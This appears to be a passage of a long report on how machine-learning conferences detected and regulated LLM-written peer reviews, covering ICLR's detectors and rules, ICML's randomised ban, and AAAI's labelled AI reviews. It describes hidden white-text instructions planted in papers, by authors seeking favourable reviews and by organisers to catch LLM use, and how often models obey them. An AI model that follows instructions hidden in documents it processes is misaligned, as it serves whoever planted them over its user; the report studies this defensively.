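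| | Plan, November 2025 | Account, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Detectors | Pick out suspicious reviews for people to check | Two detectors ran on every review, and area chairs heard about those that both had flagged |
| Careless reviewers | Penalties up to desk rejection of their own papers | Removal from the reviewer pool after repeated low-quality reviews |
| Public follow-up | A post about rejected papers and irresponsible reviewers | One total for desk rejections of all kinds, and no number for reviewers |
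| Authors who submit several near-copies of a paper | "Severe consequences", with details in a later post | No mention |

There were too many reviews for people to screen, so the organisers ran two detectors on all of them. If both detectors labelled a review entirely LLM-generated, the area chair got an email and weighed the flag as one sign of low quality, much like a review only a few lines long. The flag triggered no automatic action. ICLR said that, as in earlier years, reviewers whom area chairs repeatedly reported for low-quality work would not review for the conference again. This penalty may not deter people who used an LLM to avoid reviewing.

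The organisers gave two reasons for not punishing reviewers based on detector results alone: detectors make mistakes, and some reviewers had judged the paper soundly but used an LLM to write the review. The second reason would apply even if detectors were perfect, since they analyse only the wording.

But this approach neglected the disclosure rule, which applied regardless of a review's quality. The organisers could have asked for an explanation from reviewers who had left the disclosure field blank and whose reviews both detectors had flagged. The retrospective contains no sign that they did. A flag and a blank field together would be a better reason to ask than a flag alone, though they wouldn't prove that the detectors were right.

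ICLR has not published how many reviews both detectors flagged, how many of those the area chairs judged to be poor, or how many reviewers it penalised. It may have desk-rejected some careless reviewers' papers without reporting it. However, the organisers report in the same post that they banned community members for collusion, threats or harassment and desk-rejected their papers, so they would probably have mentioned similar penalties for bad reviews.

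Pangram has mentioned working with the ICLR organisers, so one of the two detectors may have been EditLens. If it was, and used the same cut-offs as in the public count, at most about 15,900 reviews can have been flagged by both detectors, or ten per area chair. If the other detector flagged 5% of reviews, the share Sem-Detect found, the limit would be about 3,800, or between two and three per area chair. Area chairs could have checked that many reviews by hand in either case.

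ICLR had asked a researcher who knew the paper to judge the quality of each flagged review. Those judgments would be valuable data, because neither Pangram's labels nor the studies of scores show how many of the flagged reviews were bad.

### Why invented references were easier to punish

ICLR was much stricter with authors who cited work that does not exist. LLMs often make up plausible references, and the organisers found that many submissions contained at least one that was invented or badly wrong. They dealt with these in several steps:

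1. Software extracted the references from each submission and looked them up in several bibliographic databases and on the web.
2. Area chairs checked the references that the software could not match. Many of these were false alarms, for example where authors had translated the title of a foreign-language paper into English.
3. The program chairs checked all the flagged references again by hand, so at least three people looked at each affected paper.
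4. ICLR desk-rejected every paper with a confirmed invented reference, and the authors could appeal.

The software's errors did little harm because it only selected references for people to look up. Anyone can repeat the search, and a wrongly accused author can refute the charge by producing the cited paper, whereas a reviewer wrongly flagged by a detector can't do anything comparable. Authors are also responsible for an invented reference whether or not an LLM produced it.

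ICLR says these cases partly explain why it desk-rejected more papers than usual, but gives no separate number for them. The total of 779 desk rejections is also hard to reconcile with ICLR's later post on its submission policies, which reports that about 20% of submissions had no author on the reviewing committee and that ICLR desk-rejected a quarter of those. That would be about 980 of the 19,525 papers. The 779 probably leaves out papers that the organisers removed early for breaking format rules. ICLR's post about the leak supports this, because it gives just over ten thousand papers as 45% of the conference, which implies more than 22,000 submissions.

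The organisers could have checked the references in reviews the same way. Some authors had complained that reviewers cited papers that don't exist, and ICLR had named this as a violation in November. But the retrospective describes checking references only in submissions. Most reviews cite little or nothing, so checking them would have caught only a small share of the AI-generated ones, but it would have given area chairs evidence that didn't depend on a detector.

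### How the leak fixed the original reviews in place

Authors could use the discussion period to rebut false criticisms, but the leak of reviewers' names cut it short. OpenReview fixed the flaw about an hour after ICLR learned of it on 27 November, but the names were already circulating. By the next morning, someone had posted comments on 600 papers identifying their reviewers.

ICLR also heard that people might have been exploiting the flaw since 11 November, the day the reviews came out. The organisers could not tell which score changes reviewers had made under pressure, so they undid all the changes. They also assigned new area chairs so that nobody would know whom to approach. They had considered starting again with new reviewers but decided it would be too much work for the community.

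The reset was a reasonable response to the leak, but it made bad reviews harder to correct. Suppose an LLM-generated review had included the false claim that an experiment was missing. After the authors pointed to the page it was on, the reviewer rewrote the review and raised the score from 4 to 6. The reset would have restored both the false claim and the 4. The year before, 23% of reviewers had raised their scores after the rebuttals.

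The new area chairs had to use the comments already posted to judge how each discussion would have ended. They had until 6 January, could consult two colleagues on difficult papers, and could ask for a smaller workload. But whether a false criticism still counted against a paper now depended on an area chair who had not followed the discussion and had about a dozen papers to handle.

After the decisions, the organisers found that acceptances followed reviewers' opinions about as closely as in earlier years, and they took this as a sign that the approach had worked. The finding suggests that the new area chairs didn't decide very differently. But it is weak evidence that they caught the faulty reviews, because an area chair who trusted every score would also have made decisions that followed the scores.

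### The new rule for reviewers

ICLR posted the call for papers and the guides for its 2027 conference on 28 July 2026, under new program chairs. Reviewers may still use LLMs in limited ways, but anyone who has one write or edit any part of a review must also submit the assessment they first wrote by themselves and their exchange with the LLM, including everything they typed if the conversation went through several rounds. The same applies to area chairs and their meta-reviews. ICLR suggests that reviewers "consider skipping the LLM" and just submit what they wrote.

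Authors do not see the original assessment, but senior area chairs and program chairs may use it to check the review. ICLR treats it as misrepresentation if an LLM wrote the original assessment or if the final review differs substantially from that assessment. Reviewers are also responsible for any false statements the LLM produces and for low-quality reviews in general. Penalties include desk rejection of all the reviewer's papers and restrictions on submitting to later conferences.

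The 2027 rule closes the biggest gap in the 2026 policy, which didn't clearly forbid reviewers from pasting in a chatbot's output if they disclosed it. A reviewer who did that in 2027 would have no assessment of their own to submit.

It can also settle cases that a detector cannot. Suppose a reviewer notes that a paper lacks an important comparison, has a gap in a proof and uses too small a test set, and an LLM turns the notes into 600 words. EditLens would probably label the result fully AI-generated, but the notes show that the objections were the reviewer's own. If the final review also contains a complaint about computing costs that first appears in the LLM's reply, the exchange shows that the LLM added it. Reviewers may not notice such additions. ICLR doesn't define a substantial difference, so it is unclear whether one extra objection would be enough for a penalty.

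If the original assessments include a recommendation, ICLR could find out why AI-generated reviews give higher scores by comparing what reviewers recommended before they used the LLM with the rating they gave afterwards. Outsiders studying the 2026 reviews could not make this comparison.

### What the rule cannot catch

All of this depends on reviewers telling the truth, and a dishonest one has several ways around the rule.

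The easiest way to avoid the check is to leave the box empty. ICLR then has nothing to compare the review with and must rely on detectors, which it says it may use. A flagged review with an empty box is suspicious, but the detector may be wrong, and a reviewer who never used an LLM has no exchange to show in their defence.

A more careful reviewer could ask a chatbot for its opinion of the paper, write down the chatbot's main points in their own words, and paste these notes into a new conversation for polishing. If they submit only the second conversation, the notes, conversation and review will match. A detector is unlikely to flag the notes, because a person wrote them. Reviewers can also delete parts of a conversation before pasting it into the form.

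The rule therefore works best on people who are careless but honest. It also gives reviewers a reason to hide their LLM use, because anyone who admits to having an LLM correct their grammar has to hand over a draft and a transcript, and risks an argument about whether the two versions differ too much.

A survey at ICML 2026 suggests that many reviewers would not disclose their LLM use. Kim and colleagues found that 22.5% of the reviewers whom ICML had forbidden to use LLMs anonymously admitted to using one. Among those allowed limited help, 36.5% reported at least one use that the rules prohibited. Only 1,486 of more than 17,000 reviewers answered, so the true shares could be quite different. ICLR's rule also allows more LLM use than a ban does, which might make reviewers more willing to follow it. But if even a tenth of reviewers are willing to break a rule that relies on self-reporting,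 many violations will go undetected.

ICLR's senior area chairs and program chairs also have to read the extra texts, and there were only 79 senior area chairs in 2026. If a third of that year's 76,139 reviews had come with an original assessment, each senior area chair would have had about 320 pairs to compare. ICLR will presumably check only reviews that draw a complaint or a flag, or use software to make the comparison.

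### What authors may do with AI

The 2027 rules, like those for 2026, are stricter for reviewers than for authors. Every paper must have a section on AI use. ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* requires authors to disclose that an LLM helped to prove a theorem, design an experiment or interpret results, but only encourages them to disclose that it drafted parts of the paper or edited the text. A reviewer who has an LLM edit even one paragraph must report it and hand over the original.

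ICLR also offered authors AI feedback. Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues (2026) explain in *Making Google’s Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters* that each author could have one paper checked in the week before the abstract deadline. Only the authors saw the comments, and ICLR kept the tool out of reviewing. In an earlier trial at STOC, a conference on theoretical computer science, 94% of participants found such feedback helpful. Offering it is consistent with the strict rule for reviewers, because authors know their own work well enough to recognise a mistaken comment and can safely ignore it, whereas a mistaken comment in a review may get the paper rejected.

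### Limits on submissions

The program chairs also tried to reduce the number of papers that needed reviews. Their post on the new policies blames part of the growth on AI tools, which can produce "paper-shaped objects" even for people who can't check the content, though they note that much of the growth came earlier. ICLR set two limits in its author guidelines:

- Nobody may be an author of more than 20 submissions.
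- Nobody may be an author of more than one submission on which no author is qualified to review, meaning that none of them has published at a major machine learning conference or in an equivalent journal.

If authors were still over a limit at the paper deadline, ICLR would desk-reject papers at random until they were within it.

The chairs based the second limit on figures from 2026. Papers without an author on the reviewing committee added to everyone else's reviewing work, and those that went to full review were accepted about half as often as other papers. The chairs admit that many papers without a committee member were excellent. They expect the limit to hurt some established researchers from other fields, and to tempt qualified reviewers into lending their names to papers they had no part in. One qualified co-author lifts the one-paper limit, and the same person could do this for up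 to 20 papers.

Neither limit could have reduced submissions much. In 2026, fewer than 0.2% of authors submitted more than 20 papers. About 40% of the papers without a reviewer, or 8% of all submissions, came from authors who had submitted several such papers, and the new limit would still have allowed each of these authors one.

In its call for papers, ICLR told newcomers that a typical ICLR paper takes more work than any current AI agent can do alone, and asked experienced researchers for their "slow science" instead of projects they can now finish in half the time. But researchers have reasons to publish quickly that a conference can't remove. 侯 (2026), in *一份“慢科研”倡议和一群慢不下来的本科生*, reports on a Chinese appeal for "slow research" that asked university teachers not to select graduate students by how many papers they have. Within a month of the appeal's publication, public opinion had turned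 sharply against it.

### Around 60,000 papers

Submissions rose sharply despite the limits. ICLR has not announced a total for 2027, but the computer scientist Djoerd Hiemstra (2026) put it at 60,000 in a Mastodon post on 8 October, about three times the 19,525 for 2026.

A lower figure of about 56,000 probably comes from misreading a table in Hiemstra's post. The table is in a screenshot in which the AI researcher Denny Zhou points out that ICLR 2027 received more submissions than all earlier ICLR conferences combined. Its last entry is 55,972 for 2026, which can't be the number for that year alone but is close to the total for all conferences up to then (31,128 in 2025 and 2026, and roughly 25,000 before that). If 55,972 is a running total, the figure for 2027 must be higher, which fits Hiemstra's 60,000.

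At the previous year's 3.9 reviews per paper, 60,000 submissions would require 234,000 reviews. The 18,054 people who reviewed in 2026 would have had to write 13 each. To keep the average at 4.2 reviews per reviewer, ICLR would have needed about 56,000 reviewers. Desk rejections before reviewing would lower these numbers somewhat, but ICLR must have found far more reviewers, given each far more work, or settled for fewer reviews per paper. Recruiting more reviewers brings in less experienced people, and giving each more work makes using an LLM more tempting.

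### Complaints in November 2026

ICLR released the 2027 reviews on 5 November 2026, and complaints followed within days. On 8 November, the Chinese technology outlet Synced (机器之心) covered them in *ICLR 2027首轮评审，槽点有点多* (2026), roughly "ICLR 2027's first-round reviews: quite a lot to complain about". The article contrasts the complaints with reviewers' job of closely examining the methods, experiments and theory to find the real problems. The complaints are not evidence that AI-generated reviews have become more common, because authors complain about reviews every year, and three times as many papers would lead to more complaints even if the reviews were no worse.

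Nobody appears to have published a count of AI-generated reviews for ICLR 2027. The program chairs promised a separate post on reviewers who delegate their work to AI, but on 24 November the newest post on ICLR's blog was the September announcement by Andreas and colleagues about feedback for authors. Decisions are due on 16 December, so any penalties for reviewers may not be known until later.

An outside group could repeat Pangram's analysis, since ICLR has promised in its guidelines that the reviews will again be public. If the group used EditLens with the same cut-offs, the result could be compared directly with the 21% for 2026. It still couldn't count violations, because a review labelled fully AI-generated may follow the 2027 rules if the reviewer submitted detailed notes of their own, and only ICLR can see whether they did.

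## How ICML banned AI for some reviewers and tested the ban

ICLR's 2027 rule depends on reviewers reporting their own LLM use. Earlier in 2026, ICML had tried a approach that was harder to evade, banning most of its reviewers from using LLMs and hiding instructions in the papers to catch those who used them anyway. For some papers and reviewers, it also decided at random whether the ban applied, so that researchers could measure the ban's effect.

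### Two policies at one conference

ICML banned LLMs for all reviewers in 2025. For 2026, the organisers wrote two policies and told each reviewer which one to follow. Under policy A, reviewers could not use an LLM at any stage, except in search engines and spelling checkers that contain one. Under policy B, they could use an LLM to understand the paper, find related work and polish a review they had written. They could also upload the paper, provided the service did not train on it and limited how long it kept the data.

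Policy B did not let reviewers delegate their judgement to an LLM. They could not ask it for a paper's strengths and weaknesses, questions for the authors, or an outline or draft of the review. In ICML's example of good practice, the reviewer uses an LLM to explain the mathematics while reading the paper, writes the summary, criticisms and verdict without it, and returns to it only for polishing. Some permitted uses were close to forbidden ones. For example, a reviewer could ask what a theorem meant but not for a summary of the paper.

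The organisers based this arrangement on two surveys of ICML 2025 reviewers, described in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025). They sent the first to 1,100 reviewers and got 150 replies. Both policies it offered allowed some LLM use, and several respondents asked why a complete ban was not an option. The organisers therefore sent a second survey that included a ban to 500 other reviewers, and 74 replied. About 40% of them strongly preferred to review under the ban, and about 30% strongly preferred the permissive policy. As authors, about half would have required the ban for their own papers.

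The organisers concluded that any single rule would alienate a large part of the community. Policy B allowed reviewers to polish their reviews with an LLM because about 70% of respondents said they were likely to do so, and about 40% said that having to write without one would hamper them or might make them stop reviewing. This made policy B harder to enforce, because AI wording in a review was no longer evidence that the reviewer had broken a rule.

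Authors then said whether they required policy A or would allow B, and reviewers said which they preferred. Anyone who required A had to be willing to review under it. Authors required A for 7,041 of the 23,918 papers in the main track, or 29%. Of the 16,824 reviewers who were asked, 16% preferred A, 34% preferred B and half would accept either. Support for the ban was much lower than in the second survey, whose 74 respondents probably cared more about the question than the average reviewer did.

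Even so, 63% of reviewers were under policy A, because ICML assigned it to many who would accept either policy. No reviewer who strongly preferred policy B had to follow A.

### How hidden phrases reveal an LLM

Some authors had already hidden text in their papers to get favourable reviews out of chatbots. ICML's organisers used the same trick to catch reviewers, following a method that Rao, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews*, had developed. It works like this:

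1. The organisers compile a long list of phrases that would not look out of place in a review.
2. For each paper, they pick from the list at random and add an instruction to the PDF that tells an LLM to use what they picked. People reading the paper don't see it, for example because the text is white.
3. When the reviews arrive, software searches each one for the phrases picked for that paper.

Ordinary AI-text detectors look for wording that LLMs favour, so they may repeatedly flag a person who happens to write that way. The organisers avoided this problem by picking phrases at random, which a reviewer who has not used an LLM can match only by luck. If a list has 1,000 phrases and a human review contains two of them, the chance that one of the two is the phrase picked for that paper is 2 in 1,000. This calculation stays valid even if reviewers' style changes or they pick up habits from chatbots.

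A conference checks tens of thousands of reviews, though, so small risks add up. One list that Rao and colleagues tested has 1,200 possible opening phrases, such as "This paper explores the key aspect". If every human review began with one of them, checking 53,000 reviews would produce about 44 false accusations.

The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable risk equally among the reviews. To keep the risk of any false accusation among 10,000 reviews at 1%, each review can carry a risk of at most one in a million. But with 1,200 phrases, the probability of a match by chance is at least 1 in 1,200, so the test could not flag anyone.

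Rao and colleagues add up the actual risks instead. They count how often phrases from the list appear across all the reviews and divide by the length of the list, which gives an upper limit on the chance of even one false accusation. With their list of 109,989 made-up citations, the reviews could contain 1,000 of them by coincidence and the risk would still be below 1%. If this limit is too high, they drop the most common phrases or the reviews that contain the most phrases, before looking up which phrase belongs to which paper. The method flagged none of the more than 10,000 reviews they tested of papers without hidden instructions.

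ICML used a list of 170,000 phrases and picked two for each paper. Suppose that a human review contains 50 of the phrases. The chance that it contains both of the chosen ones is about

(50 / 170,000)² ≈ 0.00000009

or 1 in 11.6 million. In 80,000 such reviews, the expected number of chance matches is 0.007. One phrase per paper would not have been enough. On the same assumption, it would have produced about 16 false flags among the roughly 53,000 reviews under policy A.

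In its post on the violations, ICML puts the chance of picking any particular pair of phrases at less than one in ten billion. The risk of a false flag is higher, because a review with 50 of the phrases contains 1,225 pairs, any of which could be the chosen one. The organisers later calculated the risk of at least one false flag among all the policy A reviews as 0.0001. That would fit reviews containing about seven of the phrases each, so 50 is probably an overestimate.

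The calculation accounts for coincidences but not for every innocent explanation. A reviewer might notice the hidden instruction and quote it in the review, for instance to claim that the authors cheated, so a person read every flagged review.

The check is better at avoiding false accusations than at detecting LLM use. When Rao and colleagues tested models from 2024 and early 2025, the LLMs followed a white-text instruction to begin with a made-up citation in 98.6% of reviews, and over 94% of marked reviews kept the mark after another LLM paraphrased them. ICML's organisers tried their own version on newer models shortly before the submission deadline, and most of the models complied more than 80% of the time. The check can miss LLM use if the LLM ignores the instruction, or if the reviewer finds it, rewrites the output, or copies only part of it.

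A match shows that an LLM processed the PDF and that some of its output ended up in the review, but not that the LLM judged the paper. This distinction did not matter under policy A, where any LLM use was a violation, but it would under ICLR's 2026 rules.

### 795 reviews and 497 rejected papers

ICML found that 506 reviewers had broken policy A in 795 reviews. It deleted those reviews and rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because the 398 reciprocal reviewers designated for them were among those caught. Some were designated for more than one paper. (ICML's post first gave the number of reciprocal reviewers as 506 and corrected it on 26 March 2026.) ICML also removed 51 reviewers from the reviewer pool and deleted all their reviews, because more than half of each one's reviews had been flagged.

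The penalties were uneven. The other 108 reviewers lost no submissions for their violations because they were not reciprocal reviewers for a paper still under consideration. When a paper was rejected for a reviewer's violation, co-authors who had followed every rule lost it too. Area chairs also had to find replacements for deleted reviews, which was hard on authors who had nothing to do with the violations.

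ICML said it was not judging the quality of the flagged reviews or the reviewers' intentions, whereas ICLR had left area chairs to judge the quality of each flagged review. ICML's approach is easier to apply consistently, but it punishes a careful reviewer who used an LLM for one paragraph as severely as someone who pasted in a whole review.

The organisers expected to catch only the most careless cases, in which a reviewer uploads the PDF and copies the LLM's answer into the form. The method was also publicly known for almost the entire review period.

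The same check flagged about 2.9% of the roughly 34,000 reviews under policy B, compared with 1.5% under A, according to Kim and colleagues. ICML took no action on these. Policy B let reviewers upload a paper and have an LLM polish their review, so the phrases could have been added during polishing. The difference in rates doesn't measure how well the ban worked, because most reviewers had some say in their policy, and those who like using LLMs tended to choose B.

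### Objections at NeurIPS

NeurIPS used hidden phrases later in 2026 and met more open resistance. In its handbook for the main track, NeurIPS (2026) forbade reviewers to use any LLM except one that the conference would provide for designated papers. It explained that authors submit their work in confidence and that nobody knows yet where LLMs improve reviewing and where they harm it. It allowed no LLMs in its separate track for datasets and evaluations.

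Some reviewers found the hidden instructions and complained on social media. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) quotes Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, who objected to "a trap that presumes bad faith" because reviewing depends on trust. Organisers already check papers for plagiarism without treating every author as a suspect, and reviewers might accept a similar check. But hidden instructions, unlike a plagiarism check, require adding text to a paper that its authors did not write.

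Auer also had a practical complaint that is harder to answer. Auer sometimes converts PDFs to Word documents while reviewing, which made some of the instructions visible. Auer assumed that the authors had planted the first one and recommended rejecting their paper, then withdrew the objection after finding hidden text in a second paper. The mistake was reasonable, since NeurIPS forbids authors to plant such instructions, and other reviewers may have made it without finding out. NeurIPS told The Transmitter that it replied to reviewers who reported hidden text and asked them not to penalise the papers, but this does not help if a reviewer lowers the score without reporting the text.

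NeurIPS could have avoided this by announcing the check to all reviewers, but it said that discussing the check in detail would make it less effective. ICML's check caught hundreds of people even though the method was public, which suggests that the loss of effectiveness is tolerable.

Sara Atito, an AI researcher at the University of Surrey, found the same prompt in all four papers she had to review and in her own submission. She considers hidden prompts a poor mechanism that doesn't address the larger problems of peer review and puts too much blame on reviewers. The repetition is a statistical problem only if the phrases named in the prompts were the same, as well as the instruction around them. In that case, NeurIPS gave up much of the protection that random selection provides. A reviewer who naturally writes phrases like "This work addresses the central challenge" or "The claims of the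 paper", both quoted by The Transmitter, could then be flagged for paper after paper.

Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, co-developed the method and led its use at ICML as scientific integrity chair. Shah replied that hidden prompts are "viable and feasible", that the prompts had identified hundreds of reviewers, and that researchers had shown "overwhelming support" because they were tired of colleagues pasting in AI-generated reviews. ICML's figures support the first two points. The third is Shah's impression, with some support from ICML's later survey, in which several respondents praised the check. Some of those respondents also thought it was already obsolete because reviewers and newer LLMs could get around it.

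### Random assignment to the ban

Most policy assignments reflected the preferences of reviewers or authors, so Kim and colleagues randomised some assignments in two ways, without overriding anyone's stated requirements. The team included ICML's program chairs and Shah, so the people who designed the policies also evaluated them.

They first took the 16,877 papers whose authors allowed policy B and moved a random tenth of them (1,686) to policy A. Only policy A reviewers could review these. The other 15,191 papers could have reviewers of both kinds.

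Kim and colleagues also randomly assigned 1,008 reviewers to policy A and 912 to policy B. All of these reviewers had said they would accept either policy, and all of their assigned papers allowed B. The researchers then compared the reviews of 940 papers that had at least one reviewer from each group.

| Outcome | Papers moved to A | Papers left under B | Reviewers of the same paper, B minus A (95% confidence interval) |
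|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% | – |
| Score (1 to 6) | 3.31 | 3.32 | +0.002 (−0.067 to 0.071) |
| Reviewer's confidence (1 to 5) | 3.57 | 3.55 | +0.004 (−0.064 to 0.072) |
| Length in characters | 3,383 | 3,633 | +199 (44 to 354) |
| Area chair's quality rating (−2.5 to 2.5) | −0.05 | +0.03 | −0.007 (−0.112 to 0.097) |

The policy made almost no difference to scores, confidence or decisions. The difference in acceptance rates has a margin of error of about two percentage points, so the ban may have changed a few outcomes, but not many.

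Reviews were 5.5% to 7% longer under policy B. In the comparison between papers, they were longer by 250 characters, or about 40 words. The experiment cannot show whether the extra words made further points about the paper or were just the padding that LLMs tend to add when polishing.

Area chairs rated the reviews of policy B papers slightly higher, by 0.08 points. Longer reviews generally got better ratings, and adjusting for length halved the difference. In an earlier experiment at NeurIPS, evaluators preferred reviews that researchers had lengthened without adding information, so a higher rating doesn't necessarily mean a better review.

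The difference in ratings disappeared when Kim and colleagues compared randomised reviewers of the same paper. One possible reason is that moving a paper to policy A changed who reviewed it as well as the rules they followed. Papers left under policy B could get reviewers who had asked for that policy, and perhaps area chairs liked their reviews. But the comparison between reviewers used ratings for only 560 papers, and its margin of error includes 0.08, so the two results do not contradict each other.

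The randomised reviewers, about a tenth of all ICML reviewers, were not typical. They had no strong preference about using LLMs and had been assigned only papers whose authors allowed it. The ban might have had a larger effect on reviewers who strongly wanted to use LLMs.

### What reviewers admitted

In July, after the decisions, Kim and colleagues sent an anonymous survey to ICML's reviewers and area chairs, except anyone ICML had already caught. Of the 1,486 people who completed it, 1,311 had been reviewers.

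Of the 732 reviewers who said they had been under policy A, 165 (22.5%) admitted using an LLM. Among the 425 under policy B, 91.5% had used one, and 155 (36.5%) reported at least one use that the policy explicitly forbade. Many also reported uses that the policy did not mention.

| What policy B reviewers used an LLM for | Rule | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Brainstorming feedback or questions | Forbidden | 24.2% |
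| Drafting an outline or parts of the review | Forbidden | 16.2% |
| Identifying strengths or weaknesses | Forbidden | 14.8% |
| Checking technical correctness | Not mentioned | 40.7% |
| Expanding notes into full text | Not mentioned | 22.8% |
| Understanding or answering the authors' rebuttal | Not mentioned | 15.3% |
| Combining the views of several reviewers | Not mentioned | 4.5% |

When an LLM checks a paper's correctness, helping the reviewer understand the paper is hard to separate from identifying its weaknesses, which policy B forbade. For example, an LLM that finds a mistake in a proof has identified a weakness. *Both sides of LLM peer review at ICML 2026*, a blog post by a policy B reviewer who won an ICML Gold award for reviewing, describes a similar case. The reviewer used an LLM to check whether the results that papers compared themselves with were comparable, and several times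 found unfair comparisons that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. This is useful reviewing, but it goes beyond helping someone understand a paper.

The same reviewer also received what looked like an LLM-written review of their own paper, with more than twenty numbered weaknesses, the lowest possible score and the highest confidence. The reviewer admits to having no proof that an LLM wrote it. They argue in the post that LLMs make careful reviewers somewhat better and hostile ones much worse, so conferences should remove bad reviewers instead of banning LLMs. That would deal with the worst reviews, but it would not satisfy authors who did not want an LLM involved at all, as was the case for 7,041 papers.

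Pangram's and Sem-Detect's counts for ICLR could both be right if about 20% of the reviews there were expanded notes. The 22.8% of ICML reviewers who expanded notes make such a share seem plausible, though that figure counts reviewers, not reviews, and comes from a different conference.

Reviewers who admitted to inappropriate or borderline LLM use often blamed their workload, time pressure or uncertainty about what the policy allowed. Among reviewers who had not used an LLM and explained why, 61.7% said they were following the policy.

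Three quarters of the reviewers who used LLMs thought doing so had saved time and improved their reviews. The area chairs' ratings provide little evidence that the reviews improved, though the ratings may also be a poor measure of quality.

### Comparing the caught with the admitted

ICML caught 1% of all reviews, including those under policy B, while 22.5% of reviewers under policy A admitted using an LLM. Because these percentages are shares of different groups, comparing them doesn't show that the check missed more than 95% of violations.

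| Evidence | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews caught | All reviews | about 1% |
| Reviews caught | About 53,000 reviews under policy A | 1.5% |
| Reviewers caught | About 11,000 reviewers under policy A | about 4.6% |
| Reviewers who admitted LLM use | 732 survey respondents under policy A | 22.5% |

The last two rows are the closest to a fair comparison. Each reviewer wrote about five reviews and counts as caught if the check flagged any of them, which is why the share of reviewers caught is three times the share of reviews flagged.

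The survey excluded the reviewers who had been caught, so they have to be added back. If the respondents were typical of everyone else under policy A, the true share of violators was about 26%:

4.6% + 22.5% × 95.4% ≈ 26%

The check would then have caught fewer than one in five of them. Many of the others were violations it could not detect. A reviewer who asked a chatbot to explain a theorem and then wrote the review alone had broken policy A, but no hidden phrase would appear in the text. The check may have done quite well at catching what it was designed to catch, which was reviews containing pasted LLM output. If LLMs followed the instruction 80% of the time, the 795 flagged reviews imply about 1,000 such reviews in total.

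The 26% is uncertain because only about 7% of reviewers answered the survey. Adjusting for the overrepresentation of Gold award winners barely changed the result, but respondents may have differed from other reviewers in other ways, as those in ICML's preliminary survey evidently did. The estimate would be too low if people who broke the rule avoided the survey or lied, and too high if they were especially keen to explain themselves. A cautious lower limit is about 6% of everyone under policy A, counting the 506 reviewers caught and the 165 who confessed.

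Kim and colleagues also ran Pangram on a sample of reviews. Among randomised reviewers, it labelled 48% of the policy A reviews human-written. The other 52% is not a reliable measure of how many reviews broke the ban, because it includes reviews labelled "mixed", a category in which the detector makes more mistakes, and because policy A allowed ordinary grammar checkers, which may leave traces that look like AI editing.

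### The effect of a rule that many people broke

Some reviewers under policy A used an LLM, and some under policy B did not. The experiment therefore measured the effect of assigning reviewers to a policy, which is what a conference needs to know when choosing one. It provides much less evidence about how using an LLM in the ways B allowed affects a review.

The ban did change behaviour. Pangram labelled 48% of reviews human-written among reviewers randomly assigned to A, compared with 35% among those assigned to B. If the detector makes similar mistakes in both groups, the errors largely cancel out, and the ban prevented visible AI wording in about 13 of every 100 reviews. Suppose that those 13 were the only reviews it affected, and that using an LLM raised a reviewer's score by half a point. The average score under B would then be higher by only

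0.13 × 0.5 = 0.065 points

The experiment could easily have missed this, since its confidence interval for the difference extends to 0.071.

The ban probably affected more than 13 in 100 reviews, because using an LLM only to explain a paper leaves no trace in the review's wording. In the survey, the share of people who used an LLM differed by 69 percentage points between the two policies. That overstates the ban's effect on LLM use, since many people chose the policy that suited how they already worked. The experiment would rule out effects on scores larger than about 0.1 points if the true figure were 69 in 100, but only those larger than about 0.55 points if it were 13. So LLMs could still be partly responsible for the modestly higher scores of AI-assisted reviews at ICLR.

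The comparison between papers is also diluted because about four in ten reviews of the papers left under policy B came from reviewers under policy A, judging by the number of reviews written under each policy. Kim and colleagues found similar results whatever share of a paper's reviewers were under policy B, though that share was not random.

Policy B never allowed an LLM to judge the paper or write the review. The experiment supports the view that conferences can permit limited LLM help without changing which papers they accept. It did not test what happens when reviewers submit fully AI-generated reviews like those Pangram reported at ICLR.

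An experiment at NeurIPS may help researchers better estimate how actual LLM use affects reviews. For each paper they review, participants are randomly assigned to work without an LLM, with one built into OpenReview that they can use freely, or with the same system and more structured guidance. Researchers can therefore compare reviews that the same person wrote with and without help, which they cannot do with the public ICLR data. But the comparison depends on reviewers not using their own chatbots for the papers they are supposed to review without help.

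## Venues that tried openly AI-written reviews

ICML let some reviewers use an LLM but never let it write the review. Other venues have openly used AI-written reviews. The ICLR 2026 count can't show whether a secret AI-generated review is bad because of its content or because nobody knows that an AI wrote it. The experience of these other venues may help answer this, because if the content is the problem, people should find labelled AI reviews poor too.

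Most of the evidence suggests that AI reviews are now useful, and in some comparisons better than human reviews. But the venues that used AI reviews openly added them to human reviews, whereas a secret AI review at ICLR replaced a human one. An extra AI review can help a conference even if losing a human reviewer would harm it.

### One labelled AI review for every AAAI paper

The largest trial took place at AAAI-26, the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, which reviewed papers from August to November 2025. It received about twice as many submissions as the year before, and its committee grew to some 28,000 people. Early-career researchers do much of this kind of work unpaid, so the temptation to automate it is real, writes Verma (2026), in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*

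Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, describe how they produced one clearly labelled AI review for each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review:

1. Software converted the PDF to text, and the LLM worked from both versions.
2. The LLM examined the paper in five stages: how it frames the problem, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It could run Python code to test the mathematics, and search the web for related work.
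3. It combined its findings in a draft, criticised the draft for unsupported claims and contradictions with the paper, and revised it.
4. An automatic check flagged possible problems, such as a review that revealed the authors' names, and a person inspected them.

The whole batch took less than a day and cost under $1 per paper, or under $23,000 in total. OpenAI donated credits to cover the cost. The AI reviews contained no scores or recommendations. Every paper had at least two human reviews at that point, and authors whose papers reached the second phase could reply to the AI review as they would to any other.

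This system is much more elaborate than pasting a paper into a chatbot. To measure the difference, Biswas and colleagues had an LLM insert errors into accepted papers from the year before, producing 783 altered papers. A single prompt caught 43% of the errors and the full system caught 64%, according to an LLM that judged the reviews. Both did worst on errors about a paper's significance. The full system caught 45% of these in its final reviews, but its significance stage had caught 53%, so some errors it found were left out of the final reviews.

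### What AAAI's authors and reviewers thought

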